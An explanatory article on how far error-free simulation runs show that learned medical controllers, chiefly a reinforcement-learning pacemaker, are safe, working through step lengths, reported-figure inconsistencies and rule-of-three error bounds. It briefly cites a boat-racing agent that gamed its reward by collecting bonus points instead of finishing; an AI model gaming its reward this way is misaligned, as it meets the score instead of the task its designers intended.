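# How many error-free steps in simulation show that a learned medical controller is safe?

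## What is a learned medical controller, and what is a test in prediction mode?

A learned medical controller is a program that controls a medical device, such as a pacemaker or a drug pump, from moment to moment, using a rule learned in training rather than one written by an engineer. Because a program that is still learning makes mistakes, engineers usually train it on a simulated patient. They can also test it in simulation by stopping the learning, running the finished program against a range of simulated diseases and counting its errors. *Show, Don't Tell* (Komp, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) reported no errors in 350,000 simulated steps for a pacemaker program.

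The pacemaker is a convenient example because its job is narrow and engineers have written down most of the rules for doing it correctly.

### The heartbeat and the pacemaker's timers

A heartbeat starts in the sinoatrial node, a patch of tissue in the right atrium that acts as the heart's natural pacemaker. Its electrical signal spreads through the two atria, the upper chambers, which contract and fill the ventricles below. The atrioventricular (AV) node delays the signal, typically by 150 to 250 milliseconds at 60 beats per minute, so that the ventricles can fill. The signal then spreads through the ventricles, which contract and pump the blood out. The muscle needs a short time to recover before it can contract again.

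Disease can break this chain in two places. When the sinoatrial node fails, the heart misses whole beats. When the AV node or the fibres beyond it fail, the atria contract but the ventricles do not, a condition called heart block. Both failures can make the heart beat too slowly (bradycardia). The American College of Cardiology's *Review on Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (2024) lists sick sinus syndrome and advanced heart block as the reasons to implant a bradycardia pacemaker, and describes a dual-chamber device as the preferred choice for most patients. Such a device can sense and stimulate both the right atrium and the right ventricle. Cardiologists call a beat that the heart produces on its own "intrinsic" and a pulse from the device a "pace".

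The device works by timers. The lower rate interval is the longest time it allows between one atrial beat and the next before it paces the atrium. In an example from his doctoral thesis, *From Text to Life*, Komp (2024) sets this interval at 1,000 milliseconds, or 60 beats per minute, and splits it into two parts. The AV interval runs for 250 milliseconds from the atrial beat to the ventricular beat, and the VA interval runs for the remaining 750 from the ventricular beat to the next atrial beat. If the heart produces the next beat itself before an interval runs out, the device does not pace, and the next interval starts early. If the interval runs out first, the device paces the chamber that is due. A heart that beats fast enough by itself therefore receives few paces, which Dole, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Correct-by-Construction Reinforcement Learning of Cardiac Pacemakers from Duration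 Calculus Requirements*, describe as better for both the patient and the battery.

A valid beat is one that the device senses outside both the blanking period and the refractory period. A pace or a beat can overload the sensing amplifier, so the device stops sensing for a blanking period, which lasts 10 to 25 milliseconds in Komp's account. The refractory period is longer, 350 milliseconds in one of his examples, and covers the time the muscle needs to recover. A signal that arrives during the refractory period may be noise, an echo from the other chamber or a beat too early to move much blood. The device senses the signal and restarts the refractory timer, but does not cancel the pace that is due.

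In addition to its timers, the device has two basic rules. It must pace at the lower rate whenever no valid beat arrives in time, and it must never pace faster than a set upper rate. Breaking either rule is dangerous because too few paces can make a patient faint, and a pace at the wrong point in the cycle can cause an irregular rhythm or death.

These simple rules can conflict. Komp works through a case in which the upper-rate interval, the shortest time allowed between a ventricular beat and the next ventricular pace, is 600 milliseconds. An atrial beat arrives 350 milliseconds after a ventricular beat and starts an AV interval of 200 milliseconds. The ventricular pace would be due at 550 milliseconds, which is too soon, so the device must delay it by 50 milliseconds. The ventricular pace normally starts the VA interval, but if that interval also started 50 milliseconds late, the next atrial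 pace would miss the lower-rate deadline. The VA interval therefore has to start on time, at 550 milliseconds, before the delayed ventricular pace.

### How a program learns to pace

In a conventional pacemaker, engineers program all of this by hand. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns what to do by trial and error. It observes the state of its surroundings, which for a pacemaker includes which timers are running and whether a beat has just arrived. It then picks an action and receives a number, the reward, that grades the choice. Over many repetitions, it adjusts itself to collect more reward. The result is a policy, a rule that gives each possible action *a* in each state *s* a probability π(*a*|*s*). A deterministic policy gives one action in each state a probability of 1.

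The agent usually starts with no information about which actions work, so it has to try them. Sometimes it exploits what it has learned, and sometimes it explores by taking a random action to see whether the reward improves, which in a simulator can't harm a patient.

The hard part is scoring the agent's actions. Komp cites a boat-racing game in which the agent learned to collect bonus points at the expense of finishing the race, because the points earned it more reward. To reduce that risk, designers can use a reward machine, a component that tracks the sequence of events and gives rewards according to rules. For a pacemaker, the reward machine encodes when a pace must come, but it does not contain the controller, so the agent still has to learn how to meet that requirement.

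Komp and colleagues trained neural networks to serve as their reward machine instead of writing it by hand. The training data were 11,000 simulated pacemaker recordings, 5,000 of them correct and 6,000 with missing or extra paces. Each network classified the last action in a window of 20, 30, 50 or 100 consecutive steps as correct or incorrect. The better of the two network types reached precision and recall of about 0.96. That is accurate enough to train an agent, but the reward machine was sometimes wrong, so an agent can in principle earn full reward for an action that breaks the rules. A test in which the reward machine finds no errors would therefore be weaker evidence than one that finds no violations of the rules themselves.

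### Freezing the controller

In the pacemaker study, the agent trained for 50,000 episodes, filling 200 windows in each before updating itself. This took 200 million steps with the shortest window and a billion with the longest. None of these steps can serve as a safety test of the finished controller, because the updates kept changing the agent and some of its errors during training were random actions that the designers had asked for.

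Prediction mode removes both problems. The weights, θ, are the numbers inside the neural network that fix its policy, and ε is the share of actions that the agent takes at random. During training θ keeps changing and ε is above zero, but prediction mode holds θ constant and sets ε to zero. Every step of the run then tests the same policy, so the steps can be added up.

It also limits what the calculation covers. Many people who work on learned pacemakers want the device to keep learning inside the patient. Dole and colleagues give the example of Mobitz II heart block, in which the AV node drops beats in a regular pattern, say every third. A standard pacemaker fills the gap at its own fixed timing, and patients can feel the difference. A device that kept learning could match the patient's rhythm, but every update would produce new, untested weights. An update may well change very little, but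 a test of the old weights can't show how much, since a correction meant for one situation can shift the network's behaviour in others. Komp warns that a network that keeps training after deployment may drift until it no longer meets basic safety requirements it once met.

Exploration in a living patient is even worse. In *Strategies and Considerations for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Komp, Boggaram and colleagues (2025) point out that an unconstrained search over pacing rates could try 200 beats per minute, or 10. Their remedy is a shield, a fixed filter that stays in the device and blocks or replaces unsafe actions. Freezing the controller after training doesn't guarantee safety either. The review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning lacks safety guarantees both during learning and in deployment.

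Prediction mode also leaves open how the program turns the frozen policy's probabilities into an action. The program can always take the most probable action, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities. These are two different controllers, even though their weights are identical and exploration is off in both.

Suppose that in states where waiting is correct, the policy gives waiting a probability of 0.99999 and a needless pace 0.00001. A program that always takes the most likely action never makes this mistake. A program that draws its action at random from these probabilities makes it about once in 100,000 such steps, yet a test of 100,000 such steps would still show no errors more than a third of the time. Now suppose that a pace is due and the policy wrongly gives waiting 0.6 and pacing 0.4. The program that draws at random will probably pace a few steps late. The other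 program waits, and keeps waiting for as long as its state does not change, which could be fatal for a patient with complete heart block. Neither program is safer in general, and an error-free test of one does not show that the other is safe.

Komp and colleagues trained their agents with a stochastic policy gradient, a method that directly adjusts the probability of each action. When they extracted the learned rules, they found a single action in each state. The agents may have always taken the most likely action, or they may have sampled from a policy that put nearly all its probability on one action in each state.

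### Steps, disease states and errors

A step is one tick of the simulation clock. At each tick, the pacemaker program picks one of three actions: pace the atrium, pace the ventricle or do nothing. Whoever builds the simulation chooses how long a tick lasts, so a number of steps means little without that length. One of Komp's example models ticks 1,000 times a second. Another, for a simpler single-chamber device, ticks six times per heartbeat interval, or about once every 167 milliseconds at 60 beats per minute.

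A cycle is one heartbeat interval. With one-millisecond ticks, a 1,000-millisecond cycle has 1,000 steps. If the device paces both chambers during that cycle, the controller should pace at two steps and do nothing at the other 998.

A disease state is a setting of the simulated heart that reproduces one disorder. Komp and colleagues modelled complete AV block, in which no signal reaches the ventricles; periodic sinus arrest, in which the natural pacemaker pauses; premature ventricular contractions, which come too early; and a Mobitz II block that drops every third beat. They added a healthy heart and a "stochastic" one that beats irregularly, which the test treats as disease states although neither is a disease in the ordinary sense. The heart's own rate could drift up and down in every setting, so that the agent could not simply memorise a rhythm.

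The specification is the set of written rules that determine which action is correct at each step. Pacemaker researchers usually start from Boston Scientific's *PACEMAKER System Specification* (2007), which the company released for academic use while disclaiming its fitness for any purpose. Komp and colleagues checked their finished agent against properties drawn from it.

An error is a departure from the specification in which the program either omits a pace that was due or adds one that was not. A pace delivered to the wrong chamber counts as both. The program can omit a pace only at the few steps where one is due, but it can add an extra pace at almost any step.

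What counts as an error depends on how the rules are written. Boston Scientific starts the lower rate interval of a dual-chamber device at a ventricular beat, while Komp and colleagues measure from one atrial beat to the next. In the 1,000-millisecond example, an intrinsic ventricular beat might arrive 200 milliseconds after an atrial pace, 50 milliseconds before the device would have paced the ventricle. If the interval starts at the ventricular beat, the next ventricular pace is due 1,200 milliseconds after that first atrial pace, and the next atrial pace is due at 950. If the interval starts at the atrial beat, the next atrial pace is due at 1,000. An atrial pace at 950 milliseconds is therefore correct under Boston Scientific's convention but an added pace under Komp and colleagues'.

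Errors are also different from harm. A pace that comes one millisecond late may break a strict rule without affecting the patient. Real specifications allow some tolerance. Boston Scientific, for example, allows eight milliseconds either way on the lower rate in its emergency pacing mode. Conversely, the standard treatment of Mobitz II block follows the specification, but patients still notice the mistimed beats.

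An automated insulin pump reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts the insulin dose to keep blood sugar within a safe range. An anaesthetic infusion controller adjusts the flow of a drug to keep a patient at a chosen depth of unconsciousness, often judged from brain activity. A heart-assist pump moves blood for a failing ventricle, and its controller sets the pump's speed to match what the body needs. These three controllers seldom have a single correct action at each step, so an error usually means that the patient's glucose, sedation or blood flow has left its permitted range.

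In each case, a test ends with a number of steps, *n*, and a number of errors. If the controller was frozen, the specification was sound and there were no errors, what can a doctor or a patient justifiably believe about the steps that nobody simulated?

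## What did the pacemaker test find, and how many hours did it cover?

Komp, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) asked whether a program could learn to run a dual-chamber pacemaker from recordings of a working one, without anyone turning the rules into rewards by hand. Komp notes in his thesis that engineers replacing an old product often find its documentation incomplete, lost or in a format no longer supported. The old device may then be the only accurate record of what the new one should do.

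The error-free test checked that this method had worked. Komp sees limited use in training an agent to copy a controller that engineers can already build and verify, and he and his colleagues write in the paper that current methods cannot guarantee safe operation. The 350,000 error-free steps cover less than three hours, which is easy to miss because the number sounds like a lot of evidence.

### How the agent learned from recordings

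Komp and colleagues had to make their own recordings. Most public heart data come from electrodes on the skin, which pick up a signal of a different shape from the one an implanted lead measures. Libraries of lead signals exist, but they hold raw waveforms, and a real device must filter out muscle activity and breathing before its timers can use them. The researchers left out this filtering and simulated a heart and a rule-based pacemaker, recording a clean marker for every natural beat and every pace, as if the filtering had been perfect. The test therefore doesn't cover beats that a device fails to sense or noise that it mistakes for a beat.

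Each recording lasted 1,000 steps. For five of the six disease states, the team made 1,000 correct recordings and 1,000 faulty ones, with errors at random places. For complete AV block they made only faulty recordings, because correct ones would have been almost identical. The faulty recordings still contain long stretches of correct pacing, which partly makes up for the missing correct ones.

The correct recordings came from a pacemaker based on a formal version of Boston Scientific's rules, so any mistake in that pacemaker could appear in the recordings. When Komp checked the formal version in simulation, he found that his model did not restart the refractory timer when a ventricular beat arrived during the refractory period. He judged that this mistake would not affect his case study. But if the version that generated the recordings had the same mistake, an agent that learned it would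 have earned full reward for it.

The team used the recordings to train two kinds of network as reward machines. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward. The transformer takes in all the steps of a window together and learns how they relate to one another. Komp compared them by F1 score, a number between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. The LSTM scored 0.95 with 20-step windows and 0.96 with longer ones. The transformer scored lower, and its score fell as the windows grew, from 0.85 at 20 steps to 0.78 at 100.

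They then trained eight agents, one for each combination of network type and window length. They made the simulated heart beat irregularly throughout so that the agents would encounter as many different gaps between beats as possible.

Every agent thus learned from a grader that made mistakes, yet the researchers saw no errors in the test that followed. An agent can still learn the right action from such a grader. Suppose that in some situation the grader is wrong with probability *e*, and that it gives a reward of 1 for an action it marks correct and 0 for any other. The right action then earns 1 − *e* on average and a wrong one earns *e*, so the right action earns more whenever *e* is below one half. Over 50,000 episodes, an agent has plenty of chances to find the difference, even if the grader is wrong one time in five.

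If the mistakes cluster, a grader that is right 96% of the time overall could be wrong nearly every time in one rare situation. In that situation, *e* would be above one half, and the agent would learn the wrong action. An F1 score can't rule this out because it averages over all situations, and a test will reveal it only if the simulated heart produces that situation during the run.

### The result

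Komp and colleagues ran the trained controller in prediction mode for 50,000 steps in each of the six disease states. In total, it delivered 6,045 atrial paces and 4,690 ventricular paces. It missed no required paces and delivered no extra ones.

The agents had trained only on the irregular heart, so the other five states were new to them. This makes the result more impressive than a test on familiar rhythms, although an irregular heart will produce many of the same gaps between beats by chance. The results table has one row for each disease state and does not separate the eight agents. Which of them ran matters less because Komp reports that all eight learned the same rules.

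The table's six rows of 50,000 steps add up to 300,000, but both the table and the text give the total as 350,000. The difference is exactly one row's worth of steps. At about 14% of the claimed total, it is modest for the safety argument, but anyone calculating from the number of steps has to choose between the two figures.

Komp, Boggaram and colleagues reviewed safe reinforcement learning for heart devices in March 2025 but reported no new test of this kind. They argued that it is "virtually impossible" to train and test an agent for every condition that could arise in a large system with many interacting settings. In conditions that training did not cover, the agent has to extrapolate from what it has learned, and it may pace too fast or withhold a pace the patient needs. They therefore rely on a permanent shield, and they want engineers to test both the shield and the agent.

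An error-free run with a permanent shield tests the agent and the shield together. In the earlier Mobitz II experiment by Dole and colleagues, the agent often tried to pace straight after an atrial beat, during the blanking period, and the shield stopped it. An error count taken at the device's output would have missed these attempts. Komp describes no shield in the test of the agents that learned from recordings, so the count of zero errors in that test reflects the agents' own choices.

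### From steps to hours

The conversion needs only one line:

hours = number of steps × step length in seconds ÷ 3,600

The paper doesn't give the length of a step, but readers can work it out from the row for complete AV block. Komp's simulated patient in this state has a failed sinoatrial node as well as a blocked AV node, so the device has to pace the atrium in every cycle. It did so 1,429 times in 50,000 steps, or once every 35 steps. If it was pacing at 60 beats per minute, each cycle lasted 1,000 milliseconds and each step lasted about 28.6 milliseconds.

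At that length, 350,000 steps take 10,000 seconds, or 2.78 hours. The paper reports 2.75 continuous hours, which is close enough to suggest that 60 beats per minute was the right assumption. At 50 beats per minute the same steps would last 3.3 hours, and at 70 they would last 2.4. The reported time also shows that the paper converted the total of 350,000 steps, because the 300,000 steps in the rows of the table last only 2.4 hours.

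"Continuous" could also mislead, because each disease state ran for only 50,000 steps, or about 24 minutes. A fault that builds up over an hour, such as a counter that slowly overflows, could not have appeared in that time unless the counter started close to its limit.

The training was far longer than the test. If the clock ticked at the same rate throughout, the agents that learned from the shortest windows trained for 66 simulated days, and those with the longest trained for 331. The recordings used to train the graders add up to another 87 hours. None of this counts as testing, for the reasons given earlier, but the researchers clearly had enough computing power to run a much longer test, even one of 331 days.

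Patients use a pacemaker for even longer. Komp writes that many now go more than twenty years between replacements. Twenty years is about 22 billion steps of 28.6 milliseconds each.

### The 56 days in the thesis

Komp also describes a larger test in his thesis, which the University of Colorado dates to 19 November 2024, the same month as the paper. He ran the trained agent in each disease state "over 2M steps" and again saw no erroneous or omitted paces. He equates 2 million steps with about 56 days of continuous operation.

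The figures of 56 days and 2 million steps are inconsistent. Fifty-six days contain 4.84 million seconds, so each step would have to last 2.4 seconds. At 60 beats per minute, the heart beats more than twice in that time. A controller that acts once every 2.4 seconds could not pace every beat, let alone pace the ventricle a fraction of a second after the atrium, as a dual-chamber pacemaker must.

At the paper's step length of 28.6 milliseconds, 2 million steps last about 16 hours. Komp's wording could also mean 2 million steps in each of the six states, or 12 million in all, which would last just under four days. The stated duration of 56 days is therefore about 85 times too long on the first reading and 14 times too long on the second. Running for 56 days would take about 169 million steps.

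| Test | Steps | Duration the researchers give | Duration at 28.6 ms per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, total in text and table | 350,000 | 2.75 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Paper, sum of the six rows | 300,000 | none | 2.4 hours |
| Thesis, if 2 million steps in all | 2,000,000 | about 56 days | 16 hours |
| Thesis, if 2 million steps per state | 12,000,000 | about 56 days | 4 days |

The thesis doesn't explain the difference. The agent ran for nearly two months according to the thesis, but for less than three hours according to the paper. This mismatch affects the claimed duration but not the number of errors, so a run of 2 million steps without an error is still better evidence than a run of 300,000.

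### The same number of steps on other devices

Unlike other medical controllers, a pacemaker must make many decisions per second. *KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) simulated automated insulin delivery in five-minute steps. At that rate, 350,000 steps cover 3.3 years.

Crowder, Abreu and Kirsch (2021), in *Hindsight Experience Replay Improves Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller to move a simulated arm by electrically stimulating its muscles, as a device might do for somebody with a spinal cord injury. The controller set the activation of six muscles every 20 milliseconds, so 350,000 steps last less than two hours.

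| Controller | Step length | Time covered by 350,000 steps | Steps in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose controller (Zhou and colleagues) | 5 minutes | 3.3 years | 105,000 |
| Single-chamber pacemaker, coarsest clock (Komp) | 167 ms | 16 hours | 189 million |
| Dual-chamber pacemaker (Komp and colleagues) | about 28.6 ms | 2.8 hours | 1.1 billion |
| Arm controller (Crowder and colleagues) | 20 ms | 1.9 hours | 1.6 billion |
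| Any controller with a one-millisecond clock | 1 ms | 5.8 minutes | 31.5 billion |

The top and bottom values differ by a factor of 300,000, so readers can tell almost nothing from the number of steps alone about how long a controller has run, and little about what each step could have done to the patient. If a pacemaker misses one pace, the heart may lose one beat. If a glucose controller gives too much insulin at one step, the excess stays in the body and keeps lowering blood sugar during later steps.

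Zhou and colleagues ran 17,640 simulations, each with 150 five-minute steps, or 12.5 hours. The total is 220,500 hours, or 25.2 years of 365 days. They report 25.52 years, which would be correct if a year had 360 days. The slip is harmless, and it was easy to find because they stated the step length and the number of steps in each run.

However, those 25 years represented only nights after dinner. Every simulation began with blood sugar in the normal range and continued without meals or exercise. The researchers had also planted faults in the controller to see whether their safety software could predict and correct the effects, so the test was not meant to be an error-free run. Adding up hours counts difficult and easy ones equally, and a long total can consist of one short situation repeated thousands of times.

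Some controllers have no fixed time step. Ikemoto, Maruyama and Hashimoto (2026), in *Application Of Deep Reinforcement Learning To Event-triggered Control*, designed a glucose controller that learns how much insulin to give and also when to update the dose, to save energy on communication. If such a controller made 350,000 updates, the researchers would have to add up the gaps between them to find the hours covered, because they couldn't multiply by a fixed step. A controller that updated less often would cover more time with the same number of updates.

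### Steps, paces, cycles and hours

Hours are not always the best unit either. In the 2024 pacemaker test, the controller delivered 10,735 paces and waited at all the remaining steps. Waits therefore made up between 96% and 97% of the run, whether the true total was 300,000 or 350,000 steps.

Most of the steps were easy. A program that never paced would match the correct action about 96% of the time, but it would fail a patient with complete heart block at every beat. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of how well a test has checked for missing paces.

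The same run has several other totals, each suited to a different question. The figures below use the 300,000 steps in the table's rows.

| Unit | Amount in the test | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | about 289,000 | How often does the controller add a pace when it should wait? |
| Paces | 10,735 | How often does it miss a pace that is due? |
| Heart cycles | at least 8,571 | How many beats go wrong? |
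| Hours | 2.4 | How often would a patient meet an error? |

The number of cycles is a minimum if the limit of 35 steps between atrial beats applied in every disease state, because a heart that beats faster than this fits more cycles into the same time.

How good an error rate sounds depends on the unit. If the controller had missed just one of the 4,690 ventricular paces, its error rate would have been one in 300,000 steps, one in 4,690 paces, or one every 2.4 hours, which comes to ten a day. The unit also determines how strong a claim the test can support when there are no errors, because the largest error rate that the run leaves open must be expressed per step, per pace or per hour.

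The disease states differ in how many paces they require. In complete AV block, the device has to pace both chambers in every cycle, so an hour at 60 beats per minute contains about 7,200 chances to miss a pace. That state should account for more than a quarter of all the paces in the test, although it makes up only a sixth of the steps. An hour with a healthy heart that needs no pacing tests whether the controller adds needless paces, but barely tests whether it supplies necessary ones.

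Crowder and colleagues avoided the problem by counting complete movements rather than steps. With exploration switched off, they gave each trained controller 100 targets and allowed one second to reach each one and hold the arm there for a tenth of a second. Reporting the test as up to 5,000 steps would have made it look as much as fifty times larger, even though a user of the arm cares about whether the hand reaches the cup. For a pacemaker, the nearest equivalent of a successful reach is probably a heart cycle in which the device delivers every necessary pace on time and no others.

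### What a tick can hide

The length of a step also determines which errors a test can detect, because the simulator records only the tick at which something happens. With a 28.6-millisecond tick, a pace that is due early in a tick but comes 20 milliseconds late can still land in the same tick, and the simulator will count it as correct.

A tick of 28.6 milliseconds is long enough to matter in a pacemaker. Boston Scientific allows a tolerance of eight milliseconds on the lower rate in emergency pacing, which is less than a third of a tick. A blanking period of 10 to 25 milliseconds is shorter than one tick, so the simulation must lengthen it or leave it out. An AV interval of 250 milliseconds has to be rounded to eight ticks (229 milliseconds) or nine (257 milliseconds).

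Events that fall within the same tick also lose their order. If a natural beat arrives just as an interval runs out, the agent paces anyway. Komp considers this acceptable because a beat could still fall between a last-moment check and the pulse, and skipping the pace could break the lower-rate rule. His argument is fair, but how often this happens depends on the length of the tick. With a 28.6-millisecond tick, a beat can come almost 28.6 milliseconds before the end of the interval and still share a tick with the pace, compared with less than one millisecond for a one-millisecond tick. If beats arrive at random times around the deadline, the longer tick makes this about 29 times as common.

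A finer clock would solve this, but it makes learning harder. In his thesis, Komp trained a simpler single-chamber pacemaker with five different tick lengths, using a method that stores a separate value for each action in each situation. With six ticks per interval (167 milliseconds each at 60 beats per minute), the agent learned the task in 100,000 episodes. With 14 ticks of about 71 milliseconds, it needed 5 million. With 16 ticks of 62.5 milliseconds, it had not learned the task after 10 million, and its probability of satisfying the rules was zero. The number of situations had grown from 120 to 4,360. The neural network in the dual-chamber study handled more, at 35 ticks per cycle, but a commercial device that keeps time to the millisecond would need 1,000.

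The number of error-free steps also depends on how long each step is. If Komp and colleagues had simulated the same 2.4 hours in one-millisecond steps, they could have reported about 8.6 million error-free steps, 29 times as many. The controller would have faced the same patients for the same time and delivered roughly the same number of paces, so almost all of the additional steps would have been waits. The test would have been better because it could have caught smaller timing errors, but not 29 times better.

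It could even have been harder to pass. Under a strict rule, a pace that arrives one millisecond late counts as an error on a one-millisecond clock but goes undetected on a 28.6-millisecond clock. Two tests with zero errors are therefore comparable only if their clocks tick at similar intervals, or if both use a stated tolerance longer than either tick.

### What a reader needs in order to check the hours

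In earlier work by the same group, Dole and colleagues report runs of 5,000 "time points" without giving the length of a time point in milliseconds, so readers can estimate the number of beats in a run but can't determine how many minutes it lasted. In the part of the run that they describe in detail, atrial beats come at time points 834, 859 and 884. These are 25 apart, so the whole run holds about 200 beats. If the heart was beating 60 times a minute, the run lasted 3.3 minutes. If each time point was as long as a step in the 2024 paper, the run lasted 2.4 minutes and the heart was beating 84 times a minute.

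A report on an error-free run should therefore first state the step length in milliseconds, even when the simulator works in abstract ticks. It should then give the number of steps in each separate run, so that readers can add them up and see the longest time the controller ran without a restart. For a pacemaker, the report should also give the programmed lower rate, so that readers can check the claimed time against the number of paces in complete heart block, as the 1,429 atrial paces made possible here. If the controller chooses its own update times, the researchers need to report the total simulated time directly.

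A test report should give the number of actions that were due alongside the number of hours, separately for each disease state, because the controller may have to act many times more often in one test than in another of equal length. It should also give the smallest timing error that the checker could have detected. If the six rows of the 2024 table are complete, one sentence would have covered nearly all of this: six runs of 50,000 steps, at 28.6 milliseconds per step, lasting 24 minutes each and 2.4 hours in all, with the pacemaker's lower rate set to 60 beats per minute, 10,735 paces due and none missed.

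## What error rate can an error-free run rule out?

A pacemaker program that makes one mistake a day would probably make none in a test of less than three hours, so zero errors in 350,000 steps can't show that the error rate is zero. The test can still rule out high error rates, because a controller that often made mistakes would almost certainly have made at least one. A short formula gives the highest rate that remains possible, and doctors use the same formula to judge operations and drugs that have not yet harmed anyone.

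### The rule of three

Suppose the controller makes an error with the same probability, *p*, at every step, and that errors at different steps are independent. A pacemaker's steps are not really independent, since each depends on timers that earlier steps started, but the assumption keeps the calculation simple. The controller then gets any one step right with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* steps of a test right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

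The higher the error rate, the less likely an error-free run becomes. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the error rate at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). It works well even for small samples. For 20 patients it gives an upper limit of 15%, and the exact limit is 14%.

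In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch (1995) wrote that surgeons were still overlooking the rule twelve years later. He applied it to published reports on keyhole removal of the appendix or gallbladder. None of the reports recorded a death or lost limb from surgical injury to a major blood vessel, but the upper bound on that risk still ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations in the largest series to 12 in 100 in the smallest.

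For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 in the first equation. The natural logarithm of 0.01 is about −4.6, so the bound becomes 4.6 ÷ *n*. This is higher than the 95% bound, so the same error-free run rules out fewer error rates.

A device that runs all the time needs a version in hours. If the controller takes *K* steps an hour, a test of *T* hours has *KT* steps, and the controller makes λ = *pK* errors an hour on average. For small *p*, the chance of an error-free test is then very close to e^(−λ*T*), and setting this to 0.05 gives

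λ ≈ 3 ÷ *T*

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) requires 4,605 hours without a failure to show with 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 hours. The formula doesn't include the length of a step, so dividing the same hours into shorter steps doesn't improve the hourly bound.

### What the pacemaker run rules out

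| Unit | Error-free amount | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Steps, reported total | 350,000 | 8.6 errors per million steps |
| Steps, sum of the six rows | 300,000 | 10 errors per million steps |
| Hours, reported total | 2.8 | 1.1 errors an hour, or 26 a day |
| Hours, sum of the six rows | 2.4 | 1.3 errors an hour, or 30 a day |
| Paces | 10,735 | 1 missed pace in about 3,600 |

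The pacemaker takes 126,000 steps an hour, so a bound of 8.6 errors per million steps still allows about 1.1 errors an hour, or 26 a day. At 99% confidence, the bound rises to 40 a day.

In Cook's *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, a reader raises a similar puzzle about proofreading. Two hundred pages without a typo give an upper bound of 1.5%, and so do 200 sentences, although the pages are much better evidence. Cook replies that the first figure bounds the chance of a typo on a page and the second bounds the chance of one in a sentence. A bound per step, like a bound per sentence, looks impressive because the unit is so small.

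For some patients, the bound per pace allows more missed paces an hour than the hourly bound does. At 60 beats per minute, a patient who needs a pace in both the atrium and the ventricle at every beat, like the simulated one with complete AV block, needs about 7,200 paces an hour. A rate of one missed pace in 3,600 would then mean two missed paces an hour. The hourly bound is lower because the test averaged only about 4,500 paces an hour across its six disease states.

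Komp's larger test lowers the upper bound on the error rate, but the size of the drop depends on which of his figures is right. If he ran 2 million steps in all, the test lasted 16 hours and the bound is 4.5 errors a day. If he ran 2 million in each disease state, the bound is about three errors every four days. If the controller had really run for 56 days, the bound would be one error every 19 days.

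### What the bound does not mean

Twenty-six errors a day is the highest rate that the test by Komp and colleagues can't rule out. It is a poor guess at the true error rate, because a perfect controller would have produced the same result.

The 95% describes how the test performs. If a controller made 26 errors a day, 95 out of 100 tests of this length would catch at least one error. This doesn't mean that this particular controller has a 95% chance of making fewer than 26 errors a day. Cook explains that such a claim needs Bayesian statistics, which start from an assumption about how likely each error rate was before the test. If every rate was equally likely, the Bayesian limit is also about 3 ÷ *n*, which may be why people so often confuse the two interpretations. For example, *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes 95% confidence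 as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its target.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show why the upper bound is a bad estimate. Their example, from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, concerns contrast agents, which radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. An old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in its first 167. The rule of three puts the upper bound for the new agent at 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk, but this is not evidence that the new agent is more dangerous. With the old agent, 167 patients in a row would have no serious reaction about 78% of the time, so the series is too short to tell the two agents apart.

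Using the bound as an estimate can even hide a danger. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 13,000 for the false-alarm rate. If that were the true rate, the chance that she had the disorder would be 1.8%. Winkler and his co-authors used what experts knew about the test to make a best estimate of the false-alarm rate, which put her chance of having the disorder at 5.3%. The upper bound made her risk look smaller because it assumed that false alarms were more common.

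The true error rate can also exceed the bound, so the bound is not the worst possible case. Littlewood and Wright warn that even with high confidence in a limit, we don't know how far above it the true rate might be if the limit is wrong.

### How long a run must last

Engineers can rearrange the formula to find how long an error-free run must be for a chosen target: *T* = 3 ÷ λ. The last column of the table below assumes a simple heart model that runs a million steps a second. This speed is hypothetical because Komp and colleagues do not report how fast their model ran.

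| Fewer errors than | Error-free time needed | Steps of 28.6 ms | Computing time at a million steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| one a day | 3 days | 9.1 million | 9 seconds |
| one a year | 3 years | 3.3 billion | 55 minutes |
| one in ten years | 30 years (about 263,000 hours) | 33 billion | 9.2 hours |
| one per billion hours | 342,000 years | 380 trillion | 12 years |

The billion-hour target comes from aviation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Rare errors also add up across pacemaker patients. If a million patients each had a device that made one error in ten years, they would together experience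 about 100,000 errors a year, although many might do no harm.

Whether it is practical to test for a target of one error in ten years depends almost entirely on the simulator's speed. At a million steps a second, the heart model runs nearly 29,000 times faster than a real heart, so the engineers can finish the test overnight. A more detailed model running at only 1,000 steps a second would need just over a year. A test bench with a physical pacemaker connected to an electronic heart runs in real time, so it would need 30 years. Thirty identical benches could finish in one year, because the formula depends only on total hours.

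Controllers with longer steps need far less computing. A glucose controller that acts every five minutes takes 3.2 million steps in 30 years, which would take about three seconds to simulate at the same speed. The 25 years of insulin delivery that Zhou and colleagues simulated would nearly have been enough if their simulation had been an error-free test of a normal controller.

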